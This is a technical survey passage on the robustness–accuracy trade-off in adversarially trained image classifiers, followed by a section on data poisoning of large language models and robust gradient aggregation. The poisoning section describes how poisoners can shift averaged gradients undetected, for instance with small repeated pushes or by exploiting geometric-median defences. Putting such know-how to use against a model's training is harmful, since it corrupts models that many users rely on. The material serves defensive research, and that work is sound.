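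Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer another argument that a robust classifier exists. People do not notice the usual perturbations, so human vision is an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and noted that people make more mistakes than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person, but not that it can match the best model.

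### Why training may not find the robust rule

Yang and colleagues' classifier requires every possible picture of a cat. With only a training set, it becomes the nearest-neighbour method. A new cat picture in CIFAR-10 may be at least 0.22 from every training picture of another class and still be closer to one of them than to any training cat. The table of distances does not show whether this happens.

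The networks that Yang and colleagues trained were far from the ideal. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93 per cent on the training pictures but 44 per cent on the test pictures. Its standard test accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent after ordinary training. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised both accuracies by one to four percentage points on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it raised standard accuracy by less than two points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which fit the training pictures robustly but do not generalize well.

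Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a robust rule can exist even when no network of realistic size can represent it. They place points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions and give each point an arbitrary label. One further coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. Points with different labels occupy different grid positions, so they are well separated and a robust rule exists. A very simple classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the last coordinate. But a tiny change can set that coordinate to ½, after which a classifier can tell the label only from the grid position, so a robust classifier has to store the label of nearly every grid point.

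With a spacing of 0.2 and d = 784, the grid has about 10^547 points. Li and colleagues' bound implies that a network needs roughly 10^91 parameters, up to a constant factor, before its robust error can fall below a fixed level. For separated data, this is a counterpart to Tsipras and colleagues' example. The easy feature is again fragile, but here the robust information is complete, and the only obstacle is that it is too complicated to store.

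Photographs are surely more orderly than a grid with arbitrary labels, so 10^91 is not an estimate for real images. Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the necessary size grows exponentially with k instead of d. They cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about ten numbers, and the requirement may be manageable for such data.

Even a simple robust rule can take more examples to find than one that is only accurate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of exactly r on each side. Any boundary between the classes is perfectly accurate, but only one withstands changes of size r to the inputs. To find it, the learner needs examples close to the edges of both classes, and the number of examples it needs grows with the dimension.

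### A trade-off caused by too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues show that robust training can reduce accuracy even when the true rule is linear, perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their example is a regression problem, in which the learner predicts a number instead of a label. The figures below are one possible set of values for that example.

Each input is a list of three numbers (a, b, c), and the right answer is a + c. Adding the same amount to a and b and subtracting it from c leaves the right answer unchanged, so a robust rule should give the same prediction after such a change. The learner gets one training example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many linear rules fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which predicts c.

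Robust training adds an altered copy of the example, (1, 1, 0), again with the answer 1. The smallest rule that fits both examples is 0.5a + 0.5b + c, which is robust because the effects of the allowed changes cancel out. If a and b vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the first rule is wrong by a, so its mean squared error is 1. The new rule is wrong by 0.5a − 0.5b, so its mean squared error is (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. Adding the altered example therefore made the rule robust but less accurate, even though the example's answer was correct.

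The problem is that two examples cannot determine three weights, and the learner's preference for small weights leads it to split the weight equally between a and b. It is costly to put weight on b, which varies a lot and does not affect the answer. In general, let the true weights on a and b be θ₁ and θ₂, with a positive sum, and let the variances be λ₁ and λ₂. The extra example increases the error exactly when

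λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

In this example, that inequality is 10 > 3. With equal variances, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. A third example that fixed the weight on *a* would remove the error.

Unlabelled data can help even without a third answer. In *robust self-training*, the learner trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label many new inputs. It then trains a robust model on both the original and the newly labelled examples. In the example, the new inputs show that b varies more than a. Among the robust rules that fit the labelled example, (10/11)a + (1/11)b + c gives the predictions closest to the ordinary rule's. Its mean squared error is about 0.09, lower than that of either earlier rule.

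Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear problems with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a larger standard error than the ordinary rule, and that its robust error equals its standard error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found that unlabelled data removed most of the loss in accuracy in a similar problem, where the true function is a staircase that a straight line fits fairly well.

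The loss in accuracy shrank but did not disappear when Raghunathan and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and added 500,000 unlabelled images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
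| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Ordinary self-training with the same extra pictures reached a standard accuracy of 96.4 per cent. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with the extra pictures and 7.9 without them. There was no such trade-off for rotations and shifts of the picture. Training against them raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, and adding unlabelled pictures raised it to 95.8 per cent.

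Experiments have given conflicting results on the effect of more labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, which suggests it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which the drop first grows and then shrinks as data is added if the attacker is weak, but persists with unlimited data if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

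### Theory from 2026

Recent theorems are consistent with both explanations. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified language-model architecture on classes that follow bell curves. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount in some of these problems and not at all in others.

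Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give an upper limit on how far the most robust rule can differ from the most accurate one. They assume that the class densities vary smoothly and that one class becomes clearly more common than the other with distance from the boundary between them. The most robust rule's boundary then lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate rule's boundary, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate rule's boundary is smooth. For a fixed distribution of this kind, the trade-off therefore fades as the budget ε shrinks.

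Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, so it applies to more flexible models too. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe it as covering only linear classifiers when they contrast their own result with earlier ones about simple classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because x₁ takes only two values in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which therefore doesn't meet the smoothness assumptions of Morris and colleagues' theorem.

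The new limit is also of little use for images at the usual budgets. For smooth boundaries, the constant is proportional to the number of dimensions, d. For CIFAR-10 at a budget ε of 8/255, εd is about 96, while the cube of possible pictures is 1 wide in ℓ∞ distance. The limit is therefore uninformative unless the remaining factor, which depends on the data, is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite training sets, but their guarantee requires at least about ε^(−3d/2) examples, which is 10^1176 for MNIST-sized pictures and a budget of 0.1.

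## Whether larger models and more data help

Learning a robust rule can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even when a single rule is both accurate and robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes that follow bell curves. A later theorem, the law of robustness, concerns model size instead. Neither result implies that a large model is less robust than a small one, and the law of robustness suggests the opposite. In both results, d is the number of entries in an input and n is the number of training examples.

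### How many examples robustness takes

In Schmidt and colleagues' task, a hidden vector θ of d numbers, with Euclidean length √d, defines the two classes. Inputs are θ plus random noise in the first class and −θ plus random noise in the second. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

A simple learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class and averages all the examples into one list, w. To classify a new input, it multiplies the input by w entry by entry, adds up the products, and assigns the input to the first class if the sum is positive.

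Suppose d is a million, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 19. With a single training example, this rule has a standard accuracy of about 99.7 per cent, but its robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 is practically zero. With 23 training examples, its robust accuracy under the same budget is about 99 per cent.

This is because w is mostly noise when it comes from one example. Each entry is 1 or −1 plus an error of typical size 19. On an ordinary new input these errors are harmless, because they are unrelated to the input and nearly cancel out over a million entries. But an attacker who knows w can make the errors add up by moving every entry of the input against the sign of the matching entry of w. Averaging 23 examples reduces the typical error to about 4, which is too small for this attack to work.

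In general, robust learning needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples and at least a constant times ε²√d/log d. For a fixed ε, the gap between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows roughly as √d. The number of examples also depends on ε² and the constants, so 23 are enough in the example even though √d is 1,000.

The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. Suppose each entry of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(n + σ²)), which is small when n is far below σ². If every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from each input in the first class and add it to each input in the second. Given the training data, the remaining part of θ is equally likely to point in either direction, so the altered inputs give no information about their class and the learner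 can only guess. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the learner chose.

This obstacle differs from the one in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, where no rule is both accurate and robust. Here a rule based on θ itself would be almost perfectly accurate and robust, and a learner with enough data will find it.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a task in which robustness needs no extra data. Every entry of an input is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear rules again need many more examples to become robust. But a rule that first rounds each entry to 1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both kinds of accuracy. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are black or white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best networks of the time at ε = 0.1. Rounding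 would destroy most of the content of a colour photograph.

Their experiments fit this contrast. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network reached about 90 per cent robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, it fitted the attacked training images but reached only 47 per cent on test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small. Xiong and colleagues found broad agreement that robustness takes more samples, but most of the proofs they surveyed use simple artificial distributions like these two.

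### Examples without labels

The extra examples do not need labels, as Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved for the same pair of bell curves in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The learner labels these examples itself, as in robust self-training, and then averages them. In the example with a million entries, the rule learned from one labelled example classifies 99.7 per cent of new inputs correctly, so 23 inputs labelled by that rule are nearly as good as 23 with true labels. The general guarantee is weaker, since it requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the matching guarantee requires labelled ones, but much of that factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

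Irrelevant data increase the number of unlabelled inputs a learner needs. If only a share α of the inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise, and so 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If one input in ten is relevant, it needs a hundred times as many inputs.

Labels also add little on real pictures. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 house numbers, with their labels removed, to the 73,000 labelled ones in SVHN, which raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that, on CIFAR-10, unlabelled pictures gave over 95 per cent of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

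### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) relate robustness to p, the number of parameters. They measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the ℓ2 change in the input that causes it. Suppose a positive output means "cat". If the output for some picture is 0.9 and L is 3, no change to the picture smaller than 0.3 can turn the answer into "not cat". A small L therefore guarantees robustness wherever the output is far from zero, but a large L does not necessarily mean the model is fragile on real pictures, because the output may change that quickly only for inputs far from any real picture.

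The law states that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p)

"Fits" means that the average squared error on the training examples is below the noise level by some margin. The noise level is the error that even the true rule would make, for example because people label the same picture differently. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is about 4.7 × 10⁷. By this formula, a model with 470,000 parameters that fits this data has an L of at least about 10, and reducing L to about 1 requires about 47 million parameters.

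The proof is simplest when the labels are randomly 1 or −1 and the model fits them all exactly. In many distributions of high dimension d, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by 1 or more is at most about exp(−d/(2L²)). At least one of the two labels is 1 or more away from that average. About half of the n examples have that label, so the probability that one fixed function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/(4L²)).

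A model with p parameters can represent many functions, and one of them might fit the data by luck. If 100 settings of each parameter are enough to approximate every function in the family, there are 100^p, or about exp(4.6p), functions to consider. The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(4.6p − nd/(4L²)), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/(18p)). Bubeck and Sellke also cover models that fit only approximately. They show that a model's error can be below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels, and they bound the chance of such a correlation in the same way.

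### The premises of the law

The law depends on label noise, because without it the true rule could be smooth and have few parameters, and a small model could learn it and be robust. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops once its error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks.

The weights must also be bounded. Otherwise, a single parameter could index a list of all smooth functions, and the parameter count p would not limit which functions the model could represent.

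The remaining premise is that the inputs follow an *isoperimetric* distribution or a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. In an isoperimetric distribution, every smooth function stays close to its average, which is a form of concentration of measure. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this premise for inputs in a bounded region, but the bound then falls to about √(n/p), so the factor d in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. The weaker bound is below 1 whenever there are more parameters (p) than examples (n).

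Photographs may not be very concentrated. The full bound is √(nd/(cp)), where c is larger when the inputs concentrate less. Suppose again that average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, and measure distances so that opposite corners of the cube are 1 apart. Then c is at least 0.04d, so the law multiplies n by at most 25, whatever the resolution. Treating the pictures as a mixture, with a separate component for each level of brightness, could lower c, but the formal theorem needs enough examples for every component. For MNIST, with one component for each of the ten digits, it needs more than 438,000 pictures, over seven times as many as the dataset contains.

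Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxes the condition on mixtures by replacing the largest c among the components with the weighted average of c. If 99 per cent of the data have c = 1 and the rest have c = 100, the average is about 2, and the lower limit on L is seven times as high as it would be with the largest c. Peter also works out explicit constants, and with these the bound on L for a model with as many parameters as examples exceeds 1 only when d is above about a million. Below that, the bound adds nothing, because any function that gives 1 at one point of a unit sphere and −1 at another already has an L of at least 1. Peter has not tried to optimise the constants, so the true limit may be much higher. For now, the law predicts how L scales but gives no usable number for MNIST.

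### Necessary but not sufficient

The lower limit on L falls as p grows, so the law does not support the claim that large models are fragile because of their size. It implies that a small model cannot be smooth if it fits noisy data. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid this. Bubeck and Sellke show that the large network can improve the small one's limit by at most a logarithmic factor.

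However, the law doesn't show that a big enough model will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits any labels on a high-dimensional sphere. It stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around each one, whose height matches its label. But random points on such a sphere are so far apart that nearly every new input falls outside all the bumps, where the output is zero, so the function doesn't generalize.

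Training may also fail to find a smooth solution where one exists. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a simple type of model, called random features, that remains sensitive to small changes at every size. In another type, sensitivity falls as the law allows once p reaches about nd.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but stress that the comparison is speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. Both parameter counts are far below 47 million, the value of nd when d is the number of pixels. The law fits better if d is an *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. Effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give an nd between 1 and 10 million.

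For ImageNet, they guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. They conclude that robust models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of 2021. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension. With 14 million images, that implies only 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. The suggestion that ImageNet models were too small therefore depends on the effective dimension, which nobody knows to within a factor of twenty.

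### What happens when adversarial training is scaled up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of scale directly. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators of varying quality. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. They then fitted a curve of the form

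loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better artificial pictures lowered E.

Larger networks and more data both helped. With good images, the most efficient use of compute was to increase the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. Increasing size alone could waste compute. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, with the same training compute. The best network was larger still and was trained on 500 million images. It reached 93.68 per cent standard accuracy and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy.

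By the law of robustness, that network was already large for the original dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million, and the network had over 300 million parameters. It still failed on a quarter of the test pictures. (The 500 million artificial pictures would raise nd to 1.5 trillion, but only for a network that fitted the noise in all of them.)

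The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. Getting close to the plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. The forecast extends the curve far beyond any network they trained, so it is stronger evidence of how much compute scaling requires than of the exact height of the plateau.

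To find out why a plateau might exist, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would correctly classify every picture the network got right, human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46 per cent. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed their original class. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed a different animal or vehicle. The benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition, so a model that correctly names the new class fails. Without those 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the human figure to 96.46 per cent.

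So part of the apparent limit comes from the scoring, but a gap of 17 percentage points remains between the network and people. The human figure is only a rough comparison, because it comes from three people who worked on the study and the attack targeted the network, not them.

Progress since then has been slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. It dates from 2024 and uses the same network design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, with an extra processing step added after training. The best model without adversarial training has a standard accuracy of 99.5 per cent.

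Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages over all the robust models, including old and weak ones.

| Data and budget | Models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of standard accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
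| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, with a tenth as many training pictures for each. A shortage of examples may partly explain its much larger loss of accuracy, though finer distinctions between classes could also be a cause. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a percentage point.

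ImageNet results have improved faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record robust accuracy of 38.61 per cent at 4/255, with a standard accuracy of 74.36 per cent. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a robust accuracy of 61.78 per cent and a standard accuracy of 78.88 per cent for a larger network. Its robust accuracy comes from a single 50-step gradient attack, which is easier to withstand than the leaderboard's four attacks, so the true improvement is probably somewhat smaller.

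These models all had adversarial training, whereas *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained in many different ways. It finds that ten times as much data cut the success rate of attacks by about 3.2 per cent on average, while ten times as many parameters cut it by about 13.4 per cent. Data quality mattered more than quantity. But the tests included random changes to the pictures, which are much milder than the worst change within a given size limit.

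*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes how language models can become more robust to hostile inputs when they use more computation per answer, which is different from making the model larger.

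## How disagreement among honest contributors limits protection from poisoners

The extra pictures in these experiments came from photograph collections and image generators. Large language models learn mostly from text written by the public, and some of those writers may be poisoners. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained on such data cannot be both highly accurate and secure. The paper describes three features that expose large models to poisoning, then proves a short theorem about averages.

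### User-generated data, memorization and disagreement

Much of the training data comes from people nobody has checked. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day would produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade, so developers are tempted to use whatever people write online. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, compared with 27 per cent for web pages, 13 per cent for books and 4 per cent for Wikipedia. A poisoner can post on social media under many names, and Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

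The models are also very large and fit their training data closely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that large models are most accurate when they have enough parameters to memorize their training examples. They expect models to keep growing, partly because of a rough calculation that they admit is an oversimplification. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, so if human-level conversation needs 1 per cent of them, a model needs at least 10^13 parameters. A model that memorizes its data can repeat what a poisoner wrote, and every added parameter adds an entry to the gradient.

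The more that honest contributors differ from one another, the more easily a poisoner can pass for one of them. Honest people finish sentences such as "my name is", "Republicans are" or "vaccines are" in different ways. Some would name Roger Federer as the greatest tennis player of all time, and others Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. Collecting more text from the same people does not remove the disagreement, because each of them keeps giving the same answer. *Heterogeneity* is the extent to which honest contributors' data, or the gradients computed from that data, differ. It is lower in image classification, where most people give a picture the same label.

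Each training step averages gradients from many contributors, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues study *robust mean estimation*, the problem of estimating the average of the honest contributors' vectors when an unknown subset of the vectors is false.

### Two explanations for the same ten answers

Suppose ten contributors each name the greatest tennis player. Nine choose Williams, recorded as −1, and one chooses Federer, recorded as +1. Exactly one of the ten is a poisoner, but the trainer does not know which.

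- If the Federer supporter is the poisoner, the nine honest answers are all −1 and their average is −1.
- If one of the Williams supporters is the poisoner, the honest answers are eight −1s and one +1, and their average is −7/9.

As with the spam filter, the data are identical in both cases, so the trainer's algorithm must give the same answer. The two averages are 2/9 apart, so any answer is at least 1/9 away from one of them. A model that reproduces honest opinion should never name Federer in one case and should name him 11 per cent of the time in the other. The best compromise is 5.6 per cent, which is wrong in both cases.

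The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose there are N contributors, f of them poisoners, and every vector lies within a distance Δ of the origin. Put N − f vectors at one point on the edge of this region and f at the opposite point. The group of f may be the poisoners, or it may be honest while f of the others are poisoners. The honest averages in these two cases are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below

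f/(N − f) · Δ

(The printed theorem halves the squared error, but the proof supports the full amount, according to a footnote in the paper.) With β = f/N, the fraction becomes β/(1 − β), the same as in Kearns and Li's bound on learning from false examples. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) also points out that no meaningful guarantee is possible if honest contributors can differ without limit.

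A simple rule reaches this limit exactly. The trainer shortens any vector longer than Δ to length Δ, adds up all N vectors, and divides by N − f instead of N. The honest vectors then contribute exactly their average, and the false ones add at most fΔ/(N − f). For the ten tennis answers, the rule gives −8/9, halfway between the two possible averages. The theorem is therefore reassuring when poisoners are rare, since one in a thousand need never cause an error of more than about 0.1 per cent of Δ.

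### Where the squared error of a million comes from

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one poisoner per thousand contributors and a model with 10^12 parameters. They conclude that no algorithm can bring the squared error below 10^6.

This figure depends on the assumption that Δ equals √d, where d is the number of parameters. √d is the length of a vector whose d entries are each about 1 in size. With 10^12 parameters, Δ is a million and the unavoidable error is 1,000,000/999, or about 1,001, and its square is about a million.

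An error of 1,001 is only 0.1 per cent of Δ. It changes each entry by about 0.001 when spread evenly over all the parameters, and a typical entry is 1. If the trainer measured the gradients in units a million times as large, Δ would be 1 and the unavoidable squared error would be one millionth, even though the model and the poisoner were the same.

The theorem assumes only that the trainer cannot identify the poisoner and that honest contributors may be far apart. Its proof puts every vector on a single line and uses neither the number of parameters nor memorization. The share of poisoners has a much clearer effect than the size of the model. If one contributor in ten is a poisoner, the unavoidable error is 11 per cent of Δ, and if one in three is, it is half of Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a share of one in a thousand extremely optimistic, given the number of fake accounts.

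### When the honest average is close to zero

An error of 0.1 per cent of Δ can still be serious if the honest average is much shorter than Δ, which happens when honest contributors' vectors cancel out. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a group where half the members hold +1 and the rest −1, so the average is close to zero.

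Suppose 1,000 contributors split evenly between Williams and Federer, and one of them is a poisoner. The honest average is −1/999 if the poisoner chose Federer and +1/999 if the poisoner chose Williams. The unavoidable error is again about 0.1 per cent of Δ, but it is now as large as the honest average, so the trainer cannot tell which player has more honest supporters.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If it is meant to name each player as often as honest people do, answering "Federer" half the time is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but if it is meant to always give the more popular answer, the poisoner can decide which player it names.

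Vectors can also cancel out without forming two opposing groups. If a million honest vectors of length one million point in independent random directions, their average has a length of only about 1,000. An error of 1,001 would be about as large as this average. But the theorem shows only that some arrangement of vectors allows such an error, and the arrangement in its proof has two groups at opposite points. It does not show that poisoners can cause this error when the directions are random.

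### Disagreement spread over many directions

If honest contributors' disagreement is spread over many directions, a good algorithm can limit the error far more tightly. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods that assume a limit on the honest vectors' variance in every direction. The variance in a direction is the variance of the vectors' positions along a line in that direction.

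Suppose the honest vectors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10^12 directions. Each vector is then about a million away from the mean, but along any one fixed direction it typically differs from the mean by only about 1. If one contributor in a thousand is a poisoner, the poisoners can move the ordinary average by about 1,000 by placing all their vectors a million away from the mean in the same direction. Checking each vector's distance from the mean would not expose them, because the honest vectors are just as far away. The shift is almost exactly the size of the unavoidable error in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example.

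However, the false vectors do stand out as a group. Along the direction in which they push, they raise the variance from about 1 to about a billion. A method called *filtering* uses this in three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance there is abnormally large, remove the vectors farthest out in that direction, or give them less weight.
3. Repeat until no direction has an abnormal variance, then take the average.

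The poisoners must move the average much less to escape the filter. If a share ε of the vectors moves the average by δ, those vectors add at least about δ²/ε to the variance. When ε is 0.001, moving the average by 1 adds 1,000, which is easy to detect, but moving it by 0.03 adds only 0.9, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement.

If the honest standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the achievable error is therefore a constant times

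σ · √ε

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. For σ = 1 and one poisoner per thousand, σ√ε is about 0.03.

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because two explanations again fit the same data. Suppose one contributor in a thousand is about 32σ away from all the others, who agree with one another. If these outliers are honest, they move the honest average by 0.032σ without breaking the limit on the variance. If they are poisoners, they should not affect the estimate. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.016σ in one of the two cases.

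Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, give a rule with an explicit constant. It considers every possible group of N − f vectors, chooses the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and takes that group's average. The squared error is at most σ² times

4f/(N − f) · (1 + f/(N − 2f))²

The table compares the two kinds of assumption for a model with 10^12 parameters.

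| Share of poisoners | Unavoidable error, if vectors may lie anywhere within 1,000,000 of the origin | Unavoidable error, if σ = 1 | Largest possible error of Allouah and colleagues' rule, if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 10,101 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 111,111 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

These results are consistent. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof, one honest contributor in a thousand can be two million away from the rest along a single line. The honest standard deviation along that line is then about 63,000 instead of 1, so Allouah and colleagues' rule guarantees only that the error stays below about 4,000. Whether poisoners can do serious damage therefore depends on how honest people disagree. Disagreement between two large political camps lies mostly along one direction, while differences in names, hobbies and writing habits may be spread over many.

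Diakonikolas and Kane's methods need roughly d/ε vectors, or 10^15 in this example, to guarantee this accuracy in estimating the mean of the underlying distribution. With only a billion vectors, the ordinary average would be about 32 away from the true mean even if every contributor were honest.

Allouah and colleagues' rule requires no minimum number of vectors, because it estimates the average of only the honest contributors who took part. But a small sample has a larger spread in the direction where it varies most. For a billion bell-curve vectors, the standard deviation in that direction is about 33 instead of 1, which raises the guaranteed error bound from 0.063 to about 2. So dimension matters when contributors are few, though the bound remains far below 1,001.

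Computation also limits protection. With only 100 contributors, 10 of them poisoners, Allouah and colleagues' rule must compare 17 trillion groups. Filtering is much faster, but the running time of earlier versions grew at least with the square of the number of parameters. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) present a version whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. Their proof requires fewer than one vector in twelve to be false. In their experiments, the method countered ten kinds of poisoning attack and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent when there was no attack. They caution that some attacks may succeed without moving the average much at any step.

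Simpler defences lack this protection. The median of each entry taken separately and the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can both leave an error that grows with √d. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or with shortened gradients. If the honest inputs are random and vary equally in all directions, poisoners can steer the model to any parameter values they choose once it has at least 169H²/P² parameters, where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. With one poisoned example per thousand honest ones, that is 169 million parameters. A larger model can therefore be easier to poison, at least under these two defences.

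### When honest contributors agree

If all honest contributors send the same vector and outnumber the poisoners, the trainer can take the most common vector and make no error. More generally, if no two honest vectors are more than D apart, the argument with two explanations gives an unavoidable error of only fD/(2(N − f)), which falls to zero as D does.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure in the homogeneous case, citing several proofs that it can resist poisoning if most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. The amount of data matters because gradients computed from a few examples differ by chance. If the gradient from one example has random errors of size σ in each of its d entries, the average over m examples is typically σ√(d/m) away from the true gradient. More data reduces this chance variation, but it does not remove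 real disagreement among honest contributors, such as their differing opinions about tennis players.

Even when honest contributors agree, poisoners can push the model slightly in the same direction at every training step, so that no single push looks suspicious. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any method that ignores earlier steps eventually fails against such attacks. It also proves that *momentum*, a running average of each contributor's past gradients, makes a successful defence possible.

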